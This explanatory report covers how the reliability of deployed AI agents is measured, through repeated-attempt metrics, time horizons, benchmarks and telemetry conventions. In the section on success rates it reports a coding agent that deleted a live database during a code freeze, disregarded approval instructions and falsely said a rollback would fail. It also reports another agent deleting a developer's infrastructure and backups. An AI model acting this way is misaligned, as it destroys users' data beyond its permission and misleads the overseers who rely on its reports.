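# Measuring the reliability of deployed AI agents: logs, telemetry and published metrics

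## What an agent run is and what reliability means

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as running code or issuing a refund, to complete a task. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software, investigate faults in computer systems and prepare insurance paperwork. An agent's reliability is, roughly, how much its operator can count on it to do the task each time. An agent can have a good average record and still be hard to count on. The operator can find this out only from tests and records of what the agent did.

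People who build agents treat reliability as their main problem. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 deployed systems between April and November 2025. Of those surveyed, 38% ranked core technical performance, which includes reliability, robustness and scale, as their top concern, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance.

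### One refund, step by step

An airline might run an agent in its customer chat, where a customer asks to cancel booking K7Q2 and get her $420 back. The model produces only text, so it cannot access the booking system directly. Ordinary software around the model, called the scaffold, gives it instructions and tools, carries out its requests and controls when it stops. A tool call is one such request, including its arguments and result. A run is one attempt at one task, which here covers everything from the customer's first message to the final result.

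| Step | What happens | What the log holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer asks for her money back | Her message, the time, the instructions given to the model |
| 2 | The model calls the booking tool with "K7Q2" | The call and its result: $420 paid, flexible fare, flight next week |
| 3 | The model calls the policy tool | The call and the text returned: flexible fares are refundable before departure, and refunds above $300 need staff approval |
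| 4 | The model requests a $420 refund; the scaffold holds the request until a staff member approves it | The proposed refund, who approved it and how long they took |
| 5 | The refund tool pays out and the model tells the customer | The payment confirmation and the closing message |

Step 4 is a permission prompt, a request that a person approve an action before the agent takes it. The right-hand column is the log, the stored record of the run's inputs, steps and outputs. (Engineers often arrange a log as a trace, a tree of timed steps called spans.)

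Both the model and the scaffold can cause a run to fail. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, scanned 58 failed runs of a system in which several agents work under a coordinator. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinator, and the scaffold then output a final answer that no agent had written. In the published labels for those 26 runs, human annotators mostly blamed an agent other than the coordinator.

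### A definition with three loose terms

Pan and colleagues define reliability as the probability that a system will run without failure over a given period and in a given environment, a definition they take from a 1990 standard of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body. Lyu, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a handbook on software reliability, gives the same definition and credits it to a 1991 ANSI standard. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (2025) attributes a different wording to the ISO, IEC and IEEE standards, in which reliability is the "ability" to perform required functions. Only the "probability" definition yields a number, and it does so only if "failure", "period" and "environment" are clearly defined, which is hard to do for an agent.

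For Lyu, a failure occurs when the user perceives that the program has stopped delivering the expected service. Suppose the refund agent pays the right sum to the right customer but skips the identity check because she typed in her booking reference unprompted. By Lyu's definition this is not a failure, because she is satisfied with the service. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use a similar case in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. The outcome is harmless this time, but the next person to type in that reference may have guessed it. Handing the customer over to a human is also ambiguous, since it may be a failure or what the airline wants. Xingyu Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, proposes that the operator settle such questions beforehand. In his example of a billing assistant, the period assessed begins with a new dispute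 and ends with an adequate answer, an escalation, an abandoned chat or a limit on turns. The failures he classes as serious include materially wrong billing advice, disclosure of private account data and a false report that the matter is resolved. A person or a model must still judge each conversation against that list, and may make mistakes.

"Period" used to mean hours of operation, which fits a telephone switch better than an agent that sits idle until somebody writes to it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, count future tasks instead. If each task fails with probability *f*, independently of the others, the chance of getting through *n* tasks without a failure is

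R(n) = (1 − f)^n.

A refund agent that fails 2% of the time has a 36% chance of handling 50 refunds in a row without a failure. This calculation treats all tasks as equal in size, but tasks vary. Wang and colleagues describe a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes in which only two actions, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent. The run is long by step count but only two steps long if size is measured by what could go wrong in the world.

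The environment consists mostly of what users ask for and how often. Reliability engineers call this distribution the operational profile. Zhao cites a test in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user who asks nine questions of the first kind for every one of the second would see about 87% success, and a user with the opposite mix about 59%. An agent with web access can also encounter pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance. A new model version, a reworded prompt or a changed filter can make last month's figure obsolete, so Zhao wants every reliability claim to state which changes would invalidate it.

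Rabanser and colleagues conclude that the classical formula does not yet transfer to agents, and they measure consistency, robustness, predictability and safety instead. Zhao keeps the classical concept and says only that the modelling gets harder. Much of this disagreement depends on the kind of agent being considered. An airline whose agent has three tools and one refund policy can define failure, count conversations and tabulate customers' requests, while the maker of a general assistant for the open web cannot. In 2025 a good share of deployed agents looked more like the airline's. Pan and colleagues found predefined workflows in 16 of their 20 case studies, and 68% of the systems they surveyed ran at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Their sample leans towards the researchers' professional networks, so the exact shares are less trustworthy than the general pattern.

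### Average success is a different quantity

Two airline refund agents can both succeed 90% of the time but differ in how consistently they handle the same request. Agent A might handle nine of ten equally common kinds of request correctly on every attempt and always fail on the tenth, such as bookings paid partly with vouchers. Agent B might handle every kind correctly 90% of the time, with failures falling at random. If each agent attempts every request five times, Agent A succeeds all five times on 90% of requests, while Agent B has a 59% chance (0.9^5) of doing so on any request. Benchmarks call the chance of succeeding on all k attempts pass^k. The airline can send voucher bookings to its staff and leave the rest to Agent A. It can't predict which requests Agent B will get wrong, and two customers in identical circumstances may get different answers.

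The distinction still matters because, as Rabanser and colleagues point out, current agents fall well short of 100% success on realistic tasks. They accept that it would become pointless at 100%, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. How much it matters also depends on whether someone checks the agent's work. Agent B is usable for a programmer who reads every suggestion, but probably not for handling refunds unattended.

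A success rate also gives every failure the same weight. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out the coding agent of Replit, a company that sells an AI development platform. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a code freeze, an order to change nothing in the live system, and despite explicit instructions to wait for human approval. It then falsely told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself. A success rate counts this as one failed run, the same as a run in which the agent misnames a file. It does not record the size of the loss, the disregarded instructions or the false statement, which might have led a more trusting user to give up on the data.

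Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. These changes to the software around the model limit the damage a failure can do but don't make failures rarer. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) records a similar loss the following March, when Anthropic's Claude Code deleted the developer Alexey Grigorev's live infrastructure and backups during a server migration.

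### How errors accumulate over a run

Long runs seem likely to fail even when each step is reliable. If a run needs *N* steps, each succeeds with probability *p*, and the steps fail independently, the run succeeds with probability p^N. With p = 0.99, that probability falls below one half at 69 steps and is about 0.37 at 100. Engineers know this as Lusser's product formula. It came out of missile work, where, according to *Reliability is a new science* (2026), it showed how fast a system's reliability drops as the number of parts grows.

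Unlike a missile part, an agent can notice an error and fix it. If it repairs nine out of ten of its own mistakes before they do harm, the effective failure rate per step drops from 1% to 0.1%, and a run of 100 steps succeeds about 90% of the time. Repair seems to depend on whether anything flags the error. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a survival game for agents, most of the agents tested eventually recovered from explicit errors such as a rejected building site, often after a lot of trial and error. They did worse at remembering details when no error message prompted them. In the refund example, a mistyped booking reference produces an error and the agent tries again, but an outdated copy of the refund policy produces no error, and every later step relies on it.

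That second kind of error breaks the independence assumption in a way that makes runs less reliable. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs and found that the original fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) likewise attributes failures in long runs to a single early mistake that the agent rarely catches or reverses, rather than to a higher rate of mistakes. The figures from Wang and colleagues warrant caution because a language model did the annotation, and because the sample contains only failures and so cannot show how often agents catch such errors and go on to succeed.

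Researchers have also used success rates at different task lengths to estimate how the chance of failure changes during a task. Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), proposed a constant hazard, meaning that an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in each further minute of work (measured by how long a human would need). Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and would succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long. In 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis and concluded that the hazard falls as a task goes on.

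*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) shows that such curves cannot support the new conclusion either. If some tasks are harder than others, the hard ones fail early and the remaining tasks look increasingly safe, even when the hazard within every task is constant or rising. The paper also reports four experiments on two open models, in which asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, which both versions of the task shared. So *p* can depend on *N*, and p^N is better read as a warning about long runs than as a forecast.

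### Tests before release and measurement in use

Before release, the airline controls the test conditions. It can replay the K7Q2 request fifty times, knowing the right answer, and can make the booking tool time out on purpose, all without moving any money. But it cannot observe the mix of requests that real customers will send, or how they will word them.

What a test result shows about reliability also depends on the test's purpose. Xingyu Zhao separates tests meant to find faults from acceptance tests, which imitate expected use to estimate how often the system will fail. He cites an old study of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the known faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred of these faults prevents only 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. A benchmark of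 deliberately hard tasks is closer to a fault-finding test, so its score doesn't measure how often the system would fail in customers' use.

An acceptance test needs a statement of uncertainty. If an agent succeeds in 90 of 100 independent runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 83% to 94%. The "95%" means that across many repeats of the test, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate.

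Zhao's sample criterion for the billing assistant is that the upper 95% bound on the rate of serious failures must be below 2.5%. Meeting it requires 119 independent conversations with no serious failures. If all 119 came from the same afternoon of cancelled flights, they would count as far fewer independent conversations, because whether the assistant misread one policy would affect them all. More runs narrow the interval but don't correct an unrepresentative mix of requests or a biased judge.

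Once the agent is in use, the log records real requests and their consequences. But the airline no longer has an answer key, and each customer asks only once, so it cannot tell whether a success was lucky or repeatable. Complaints are also a skewed sample, because a customer who receives $50 too much may never report it. If the success rate drops in March, the cause may be a new model version or a new fare rule that brings harder questions.

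Many teams rely on this second kind of evidence anyway. Pan and colleagues found that 75% of their case-study teams had no benchmark set and relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions on live traffic. Coding agents are easier to check because teams can compile the program and run its tests within minutes. One team with an AI agent for insurance learned of mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays in patients' approvals.

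## 2024: measuring success over repeated attempts

Most agent benchmarks before 2024 gave the agent everything it needed at the start and then left it to work alone. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is much closer to the airline's refund chat. The customer reveals what she wants bit by bit, and a company policy limits what the agent may do. The researchers worked at Sierra, which sells customer-service agents. They also proposed pass^k to score consistency over repeated attempts.

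### A shop with simulated customers

τ-bench (tau-bench) has two settings, an online shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. The shop has a database of 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent gets a written policy and 15 tools, seven of which change the database. A second language model, GPT-4, plays the customer from an instruction that the agent never sees.

In one task the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy allows one return or one exchange per delivered order, so she can't have both. Under her instruction, she will take whichever saves her more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. The agent has to find the order, work out the two sums and book the return with a refund to her credit card.

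When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the only correct final state. It also searches the agent's messages for "54.04" and "41.64", the two amounts. The score is

r = r_action × r_output,

where each factor is 0 or 1, so a run with the right return and a missing amount fails. The conversation can take any course. Such a simple check works only if each task has exactly one correct ending, so Yao and colleagues ran every shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected those with low success rates for ambiguities.

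The check doesn't cover the steps the agent took. An agent that books Mei's return without asking her to confirm breaks the policy but still passes, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. Scores can therefore overstate how well agents follow rules, while faulty tasks can make scores too low.

The best agent in 2024 used GPT-4o and succeeded on 61.2% of single attempts in the shop and 35.2% at the airline. Its pass^8 in the shop was below 25%. The researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero for the agent and one for the customer. So most of the variation presumably came from the customer's phrasing, which would also vary for a real agent.

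The airline tasks also tested whether the agent followed the rules better than the shop tasks did. Without the policy document, GPT-4o's score fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks, but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the shop tasks. The agent apparently needed only common sense for most of the shop tasks it got right.

τ-bench's successor, τ²-bench, also gives the customer tools. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes its 114 new telecom tasks, in which the customer and agent troubleshoot together and can both act. The scoring is still disputed. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark modelled on τ-bench, reports that some remaining tasks are unsolvable or have no single correct ending, and that an averaging method overestimates some models. A 2026 score is comparable with GPT-4o's earlier scores only if it comes from the same benchmark version, tasks and averaging method.

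### Estimating pass@k and pass^k from a set of runs

Researchers who tested models on programming already used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits programming because unit tests can identify the attempt that works. Both quantities can be calculated from the same data.

Suppose an agent attempts one task n times and succeeds c times. There are C(n,k) ways to choose k of those runs, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k things from n. Of these selections, C(c,k) contain only successes and C(n−c,k) contain only failures. So the estimates for the task are

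pass^k = C(c,k) / C(n,k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k),

and the benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. (C is zero when there are fewer than k runs to pick from.)

These estimates are right on average. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, any k of them all succeed with probability p^k, so the average over every selection of k runs also has expected value p^k. The shortcut (c/n)^k is too high on average, because a lucky count raises the result more than an equally unlucky count lowers it. With 8 successes in 10 runs and k = 4, the shortcut gives 0.41, while the proper estimate is 70/210, or 0.33.

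On a single task, the estimate is very noisy when k is close to n. For example, if an agent with a true success rate of 80% is run ten times and k = 8, ten successes give an estimate of 1, nine give 0.2, eight give about 0.02 and fewer give zero. Weighted by how often each count occurs, these estimates average exactly 0.8^8, or about 0.168. Averaging over a hundred tasks gives a much steadier estimate.

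The pass^k metric raises each task's success rate to the power k before averaging across tasks, so nobody can calculate it from a benchmark's average success rate alone. If GPT-4o had had a 61.2% chance of success on every shop task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. The published figure was just under 25%, so GPT-4o must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely.

### Two agents that both average 80%

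Two hypothetical agents attempt the same ten tasks. The steady agent always solves the same eight and never solves the other two. The erratic agent has an 80% chance of solving each task.

| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass^2 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| pass^4 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| pass^8 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| pass@4 | 0.80 | 0.998 |

The steady agent is easier to deploy in most jobs because staff can take over the two tasks it fails, as they can with Agent A's voucher bookings. They would have to check all ten of the erratic agent's tasks.

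This advantage depends on recognising the bad tasks before the agent starts. The operator gains little if they look like ordinary requests until the money has gone to the wrong card. It also takes many runs to know that an agent is steady. Eight successes in eight runs of one task are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 69%. Success in all 64 runs across the eight good tasks puts the average failure rate below about 5%, if the runs are independent.

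An agent can have a low pass^k and still be consistent. One that fails every task on every attempt scores zero, even though its outcomes never vary. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues later scored outcome consistency separately from success.

### When a second attempt helps

The pass^k metric penalises variation that a programmer with a good set of tests can fix by trying again. Four attempts by the erratic agent produce at least one working program 99.8% of the time, while the steady agent never gets past 80%. This programmer should prefer the erratic agent and look at pass@k.

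But that calculation assumes that somebody notices every failure. Suppose customers notice only half of the erratic agent's failures and retry whenever they notice one. Each attempt then ends in success (80%), an unnoticed failure (10%) or a retry (10%). Even with unlimited retries, the final success rate is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. Advice is especially hard to check. Rabanser and colleagues mention a New York City government chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice, and the business owners who needed to ask it probably didn't know enough to spot the mistake.

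A retry also has to start from the same state as the first attempt. τ-bench restores its database between runs, which a real shop can't do. In one failed run, a customer wanted to exchange "a couple of items". The policy allows one exchange per order and requires the agent to list all the items first. GPT-4o exchanged one item straight away, so the other could no longer be exchanged, and in a real shop even a flawless second run would have failed for the same reason.

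An agent can't retry when its first attempt does something nobody can undo, such as disclosing a customer's private data or deleting the only copy of a file. It also can't retry after the customer has hung up or the deadline has passed. Yao and colleagues dismissed methods that let an agent learn from failed attempts because a real agent has "one chance to serve the user".

The objection is partly right. A customer who asks once has the same 80% chance of success with either agent, and pass^8 doesn't measure the probability of any outcome she will experience. It is useful to the operator, who wants to know whether successes and failures will repeat. Eight is also just a convention, and an airline that gets the same request thousands of times a day could reasonably want to measure over many more attempts.

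### Time horizons: fixing the success rate first

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sets a required success rate and estimates how long a task can be before an agent falls below it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes in half of its attempts. Task length is the time a human expert needs, and the agent is often several times faster.

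METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. In its simplest form the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the point where the same curve passes through 0.8.

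GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to figures from METR's report relayed in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The gap is wide because the curve of success against task length is shallow, with a β of about 0.8. If the time a task takes humans perfectly predicted its difficulty for an agent, success would drop from near 100% to near zero at one length, and the two horizons would nearly coincide. In practice, an agent may find one two-hour task trivial and be unable to do another.

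In METR's breakdown of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. With six runs per task, that would be a pass^6 of about one third. With a 50% chance of success on every run, pass^6 would have been under 2%. Around its 50% horizon, then, GPT-5 was more consistent across runs of the same task than "succeeds half the time" suggests.

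An operator would usually want a success rate above 80%. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99% gives a horizon of about 30 seconds. That figure only illustrates how fast the horizon shrinks, and METR declines to publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

The 50% horizon has grown quickly since GPT-5:

- Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reading METR's data file in October 2026, lists about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours.
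- Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, blames the width on a shortage of very long tasks, many of which have guessed human times.
- In November 2026 METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

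METR has found that the 80% horizon grows at a similar rate to the 50% horizon. At GPT-5's ratio between the two, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 7 hours. This is a rough estimate because the ratio can vary between models.

The trend is more robust than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data treating the human times as uncertain and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. Counting failed human attempts, however, raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

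In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined the curve using 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for AI. GPT-5's 80% horizon falls in this range, so a small change in its success rate could move the horizon by many minutes.

None of these horizons applies directly to a refund agent. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can score most of them. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result.

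### Easy questions, sixteen times over

By late 2026 the leading models could answer easy questions nearly every time, and their remaining failures were hard to see in an average score. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), all at Google, built a test to expose these failures. It has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants that change details such as the names or layout. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

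Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models six times on every question. Their strictest score, family pass^4, is the chance that a model gets all four versions right four times each, which makes 16 correct answers. For a family in which the model answered version j correctly c_j times out of six, the estimate is

family pass^4 = product over j = 1 to 4 of C(c_j,4) / C(6,4).

A single wrong run lowers the score sharply. A model that is right on 23 of a family's 24 runs scores C(5,4)/C(6,4), or one third. If it gets the same version wrong twice, it scores one fifteenth.

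| Model | One try | Same question, 4 of 4 | Whole family, 16 of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models, in the first five rows, scored 96% to 98% on one try but averaged 86% on the 16-answer test. Neighbouring rows are too close to rank with confidence, since the 95% margins on the last column are 4 to 6 points for those five. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 is clear, at less than 7 points on one try and 29 on whole families. Part of the gap comes from refusals, which count as failures. Counting every failure without an answer as correct would raise Opus 5.5 to 67.4%.

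GPT-6.2 Astra is close to the steady agent. Its score barely drops when it has to answer the same question correctly four times, so its few failures are mostly on questions it always gets wrong. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on families came from questions a model never got right, and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

Even the fixed failures are hard to plan for. A model that failed one version of a question was only slightly more likely to fail the others. If Gemini 4 Carbon's failures on the four versions had been unrelated, its family score would have been 77.4%, compared with the actual 80.5%. An operator who learned that it had miscounted the coffee mugs in one picture would know little about whether it would miscount them in the next. However, different models often failed the same version. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models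 failed the same version, while the other three versions caused only 11 failed runs among all the models. People had checked that the four versions followed the same logic, but they were not equivalent for the models.

Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of several calibration models had got it wrong at least once, so the 86% doesn't estimate how often models fail at everyday questions. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so the selection wasn't aimed at them, but it still favoured questions that models find hard. Mistakes in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers.

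There is no comparable human score, because the researchers did not ask people to answer all four versions of a question four times each. Four people tried each original question, and the researchers kept only families in which at least three of them got it right. Individuals answered those original questions correctly 90.8% of the time.

*Humanity's First Exam* tests question answering. The model receives one message and gives one answer, without tools. Kelly and colleagues left agents for future work, so the exam's scores don't measure how often an agent would catch a misread screenshot during a long run.

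## 2024 to 2026: recording what an agent did, and with whose permission

If a customer disputes a March refund in June, the airline has to find out which fare rules the agent read, how large a refund it requested and who approved the payment. It can do so only if the scaffold recorded these details at the time.

### Tracing comes from distributed software

Engineers developed tracing for websites built from many programs. When a shopper places an order, one program accepts it and calls others that check the stock, charge the card and book the delivery. If each program keeps only its own log, the record of a slow order is scattered across several logs. With tracing, every program labels its part of the work with the same identifier for that order. Each part is called a span, and it has a name, a start and end time, a link to the span that started it and a set of named fields. The links join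 the spans into a tree, called a trace.

freeCodeCamp uses a similar order to explain how traces differ from metrics, which are numbers summed over a period, such as refunds per hour, and from event records, which describe one occurrence and its time. All three are telemetry, the data that a running system sends out automatically about its own operation.

An agent's run has the same structure as the shopper's order. The scaffold calls a model, the model requests a tool, and the tool may call a server at another company. According to Anthropic's monitoring documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, can pass the trace's identifier to the commands it runs, so a program it starts can add its own spans to the same trace.

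OpenTelemetry is an open project that maintains a common format for telemetry, so that a company can change where it stores and displays the data without rewriting its software. At first, the makers of monitoring tools for language models each invented their own field names. OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability* describes how some agent frameworks had recording built in while others left it to outside tools. In early 2024, a group formed within the project to agree on common names.

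The resulting "semantic conventions" are a list of spans and fields with their meanings. Engineers still have to write the code that produces the spans, which takes a lot of time for each new framework. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes an attempt to have agents do much of this work. The agents write the code, a tool called Weaver checks the telemetry against the conventions, and engineers review the plan and the result.

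### One refund as a tree of spans

The conventions define a span for each kind of step, mainly in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*:

- `create_agent` covers setting up an agent, usually on a remote service. The airline does this once, not for every customer.
- `invoke_agent` covers one call to the agent.
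- `invoke_workflow` covers a process that combines several agents, for instance if the refund agent worked alongside a fraud-checking agent.
- `chat` covers one call to the model.
- `execute_tool` covers one use of a tool.

With invented values, the refund for booking K7Q2 would look like this:

```
invoke_agent refund-agent           261.3 s   7,670 tokens in, 208 out
├── chat model-a                      2.1 s   1,450 in, 38 out
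├── execute_tool get_booking          0.3 s
├── chat model-a                      1.8 s   1,630 in, 35 out
├── execute_tool get_refund_policy    0.2 s
├── chat model-a                      2.4 s   2,240 in, 61 out
│     (252.0 s with no span, while a staff member decides)
├── execute_tool issue_refund         0.9 s
└── chat model-a                      1.6 s   2,350 in, 74 out
```

Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The input grows with each call to the model because the scaffold resends the whole conversation plus the latest tool result.

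The top span also has fields for the agent's name and version, the model's provider and a conversation identifier. The version lets the airline compare runs before and after a change to the agent, if someone also updated the version number. Each `chat` span has one field for the model the scaffold requested and another for the model that generated the response. The two can differ, for example when "gpt-4-0613" handles a request for "gpt-4".

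The span for the payment itself could hold the following:

| Field | Value | Status in the conventions |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | execute_tool | Required |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | issue_refund | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | call_81 | Recommended if available |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | booking K7Q2, amount 420 | Opt-in |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | payment confirmed | Opt-in |
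| `error.type` | (absent) | Required if the operation ended in an error |

An error here means that the operation itself failed. If the booking tool takes too long to respond, for example, its span gets the error type "timeout". A silent error, such as an answer based on an outdated refund policy, isn't marked on any span, so an error count misses it.

A refusal by the model can also be counted as a success. Claude Code records refusals as a separate event because they arrive as normal responses, and a team that counts only failed requests will miss them. The top span of a Claude Code trace never has an error status, even when something below it fails. To compute a success rate, an operator therefore needs another source of judgment, such as a test, a reviewer or a judge model. Version 1.38 of the conventions added an evaluation event, according to Greptime (2026), a database company that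 has tracked the changes between versions.

A trace doesn't always correspond to a run either. Claude Code starts a new trace for every message from the user. If the refund agent did the same, a customer who sent three messages would produce three traces, and the airline would have to group them by conversation identifier before counting successes. Agent frameworks also differ in what they report, so the same process can look like one workflow in one framework and several nested agents in another. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, developers should use the workflow span only if their software can reliably distinguish a workflow from an agent. CrewAI, a framework that groups agents into "crews", should therefore report workflows, while Google's ADK, whose workflows are themselves agents, should not.

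### Message contents are off by default

The conventions leave out instructions, messages, tool arguments and tool results unless the operator opts in. OpenTelemetry attributes this default to storage costs, regulation, and the need to let different people see operational data and user data. Developers can keep the default, record the full contents on the spans, which suits test environments, or store the contents separately and put only a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for busy or sensitive production systems.

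Without recorded contents, the airline can count tool calls, see their order, time them and work out what each run cost. But a span for a $420 refund looks like one for a $4,200 refund, and the airline can't check whether the agent followed the policy or told the customer the truth. OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, points out that engineers can usually fix a slow database query without reading the data, whereas fixing a bad answer from a model usually means reading the prompt and the answer.

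Claude Code follows the same principle. By default its events give the length of a prompt but not its text, and the name of a built-in tool but not its arguments. Separate settings turn on prompts, responses, tool arguments, tool output and the complete requests to the model. Even with every one of them on, the record has holes:

- The span event for a tool's output exists only for calls that returned successfully. For a call that failed, the operator has to rely on the error message in another event.
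- Most recorded texts stop at 60 KB by default, and single tool arguments stop at 512 characters in one of the fields.
- Claude Code always removes the model's extended thinking, its written reasoning before an answer, from the stored requests and responses.

The last omission means that the log shows what the agent did and wrote to the user, but often not how it arrived there.

### The conventions are still in development

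Secondary sources disagree about whether the conventions became stable in June 2026. Business Tech Navigator presents them as an established standard, but wrongly says that each trace starts with a span called `gen_ai.system`. That was the name of a field, which `gen_ai.provider.name` replaced in version 1.37, according to Greptime's list of changes.

OpenTelemetry set up a separate repository for its generative AI conventions in May and moved them there in June. The old pages now carry OpenTelemetry's *Moved* notice. Boyu Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the conventions had "Development" status in the new repository and no official release as of August 21. The repository's front page has the line "No releases published" and a "TODO" in place of the address of the schema, the machine-readable definition. OpenTelemetry's blog (2026) announced two other software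 releases between October 29 and November 16, but not a release of the conventions. The conventions are usable and widely discussed, but unfinished.

Reliability is hard to measure over months because the names and meanings of recorded fields change. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* says that existing software using version 1.36 or older should keep producing the old fields unless the user switches, so two services in one company may use different names for the same thing. A chart that looks for the wrong name shows zero, usually without a warning. OpenTelemetry's blog noted in November that any empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting.

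Two numbers with similar names can also measure different things. In the conventions, input tokens include text that the provider had already cached from an earlier call, but in Claude Code's own telemetry they don't. Suppose a run reads 7,670 tokens, of which 7,000 come from the cache and 470 are newly written to it. Claude Code reports only the remaining 200 as input tokens, so the operator has to add the three figures before comparing the run with one from another agent.

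### What a permission record needs

The span tree for the refund shows that the agent paid $420, but not who authorized the payment. The agent was waiting for a staff member for almost all of the run's 261 seconds, and this wait appears in the tree only as a gap between two spans.

A complete permission record must include what the agent asked to do, which rule or person allowed it, how much authority that person or the agent had, what the decision was, when it was made, and whether anyone reversed it. Claude Code covers more of these than the conventions do.

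| Part of the record | In the refund example | OpenTelemetry conventions | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action requested | Refund $420 on booking K7Q2 | Tool name; arguments opt-in | Tool name; arguments opt-in |
| Rule or person | Staff member 118, under the rule for refunds above $300 | No field | Automatic settings, a program or the user, but not which rule |
| Authority delegated | The agent may pay up to $300 alone; staff member 118 may approve up to $1,000 | No field | Changes of permission mode; redacted policy settings opt-in |
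| Decision | Approved | No field | Accept or reject |
| Time | 14:06:28 | Start and end of the tool's execution only | Time of the decision and length of the wait |
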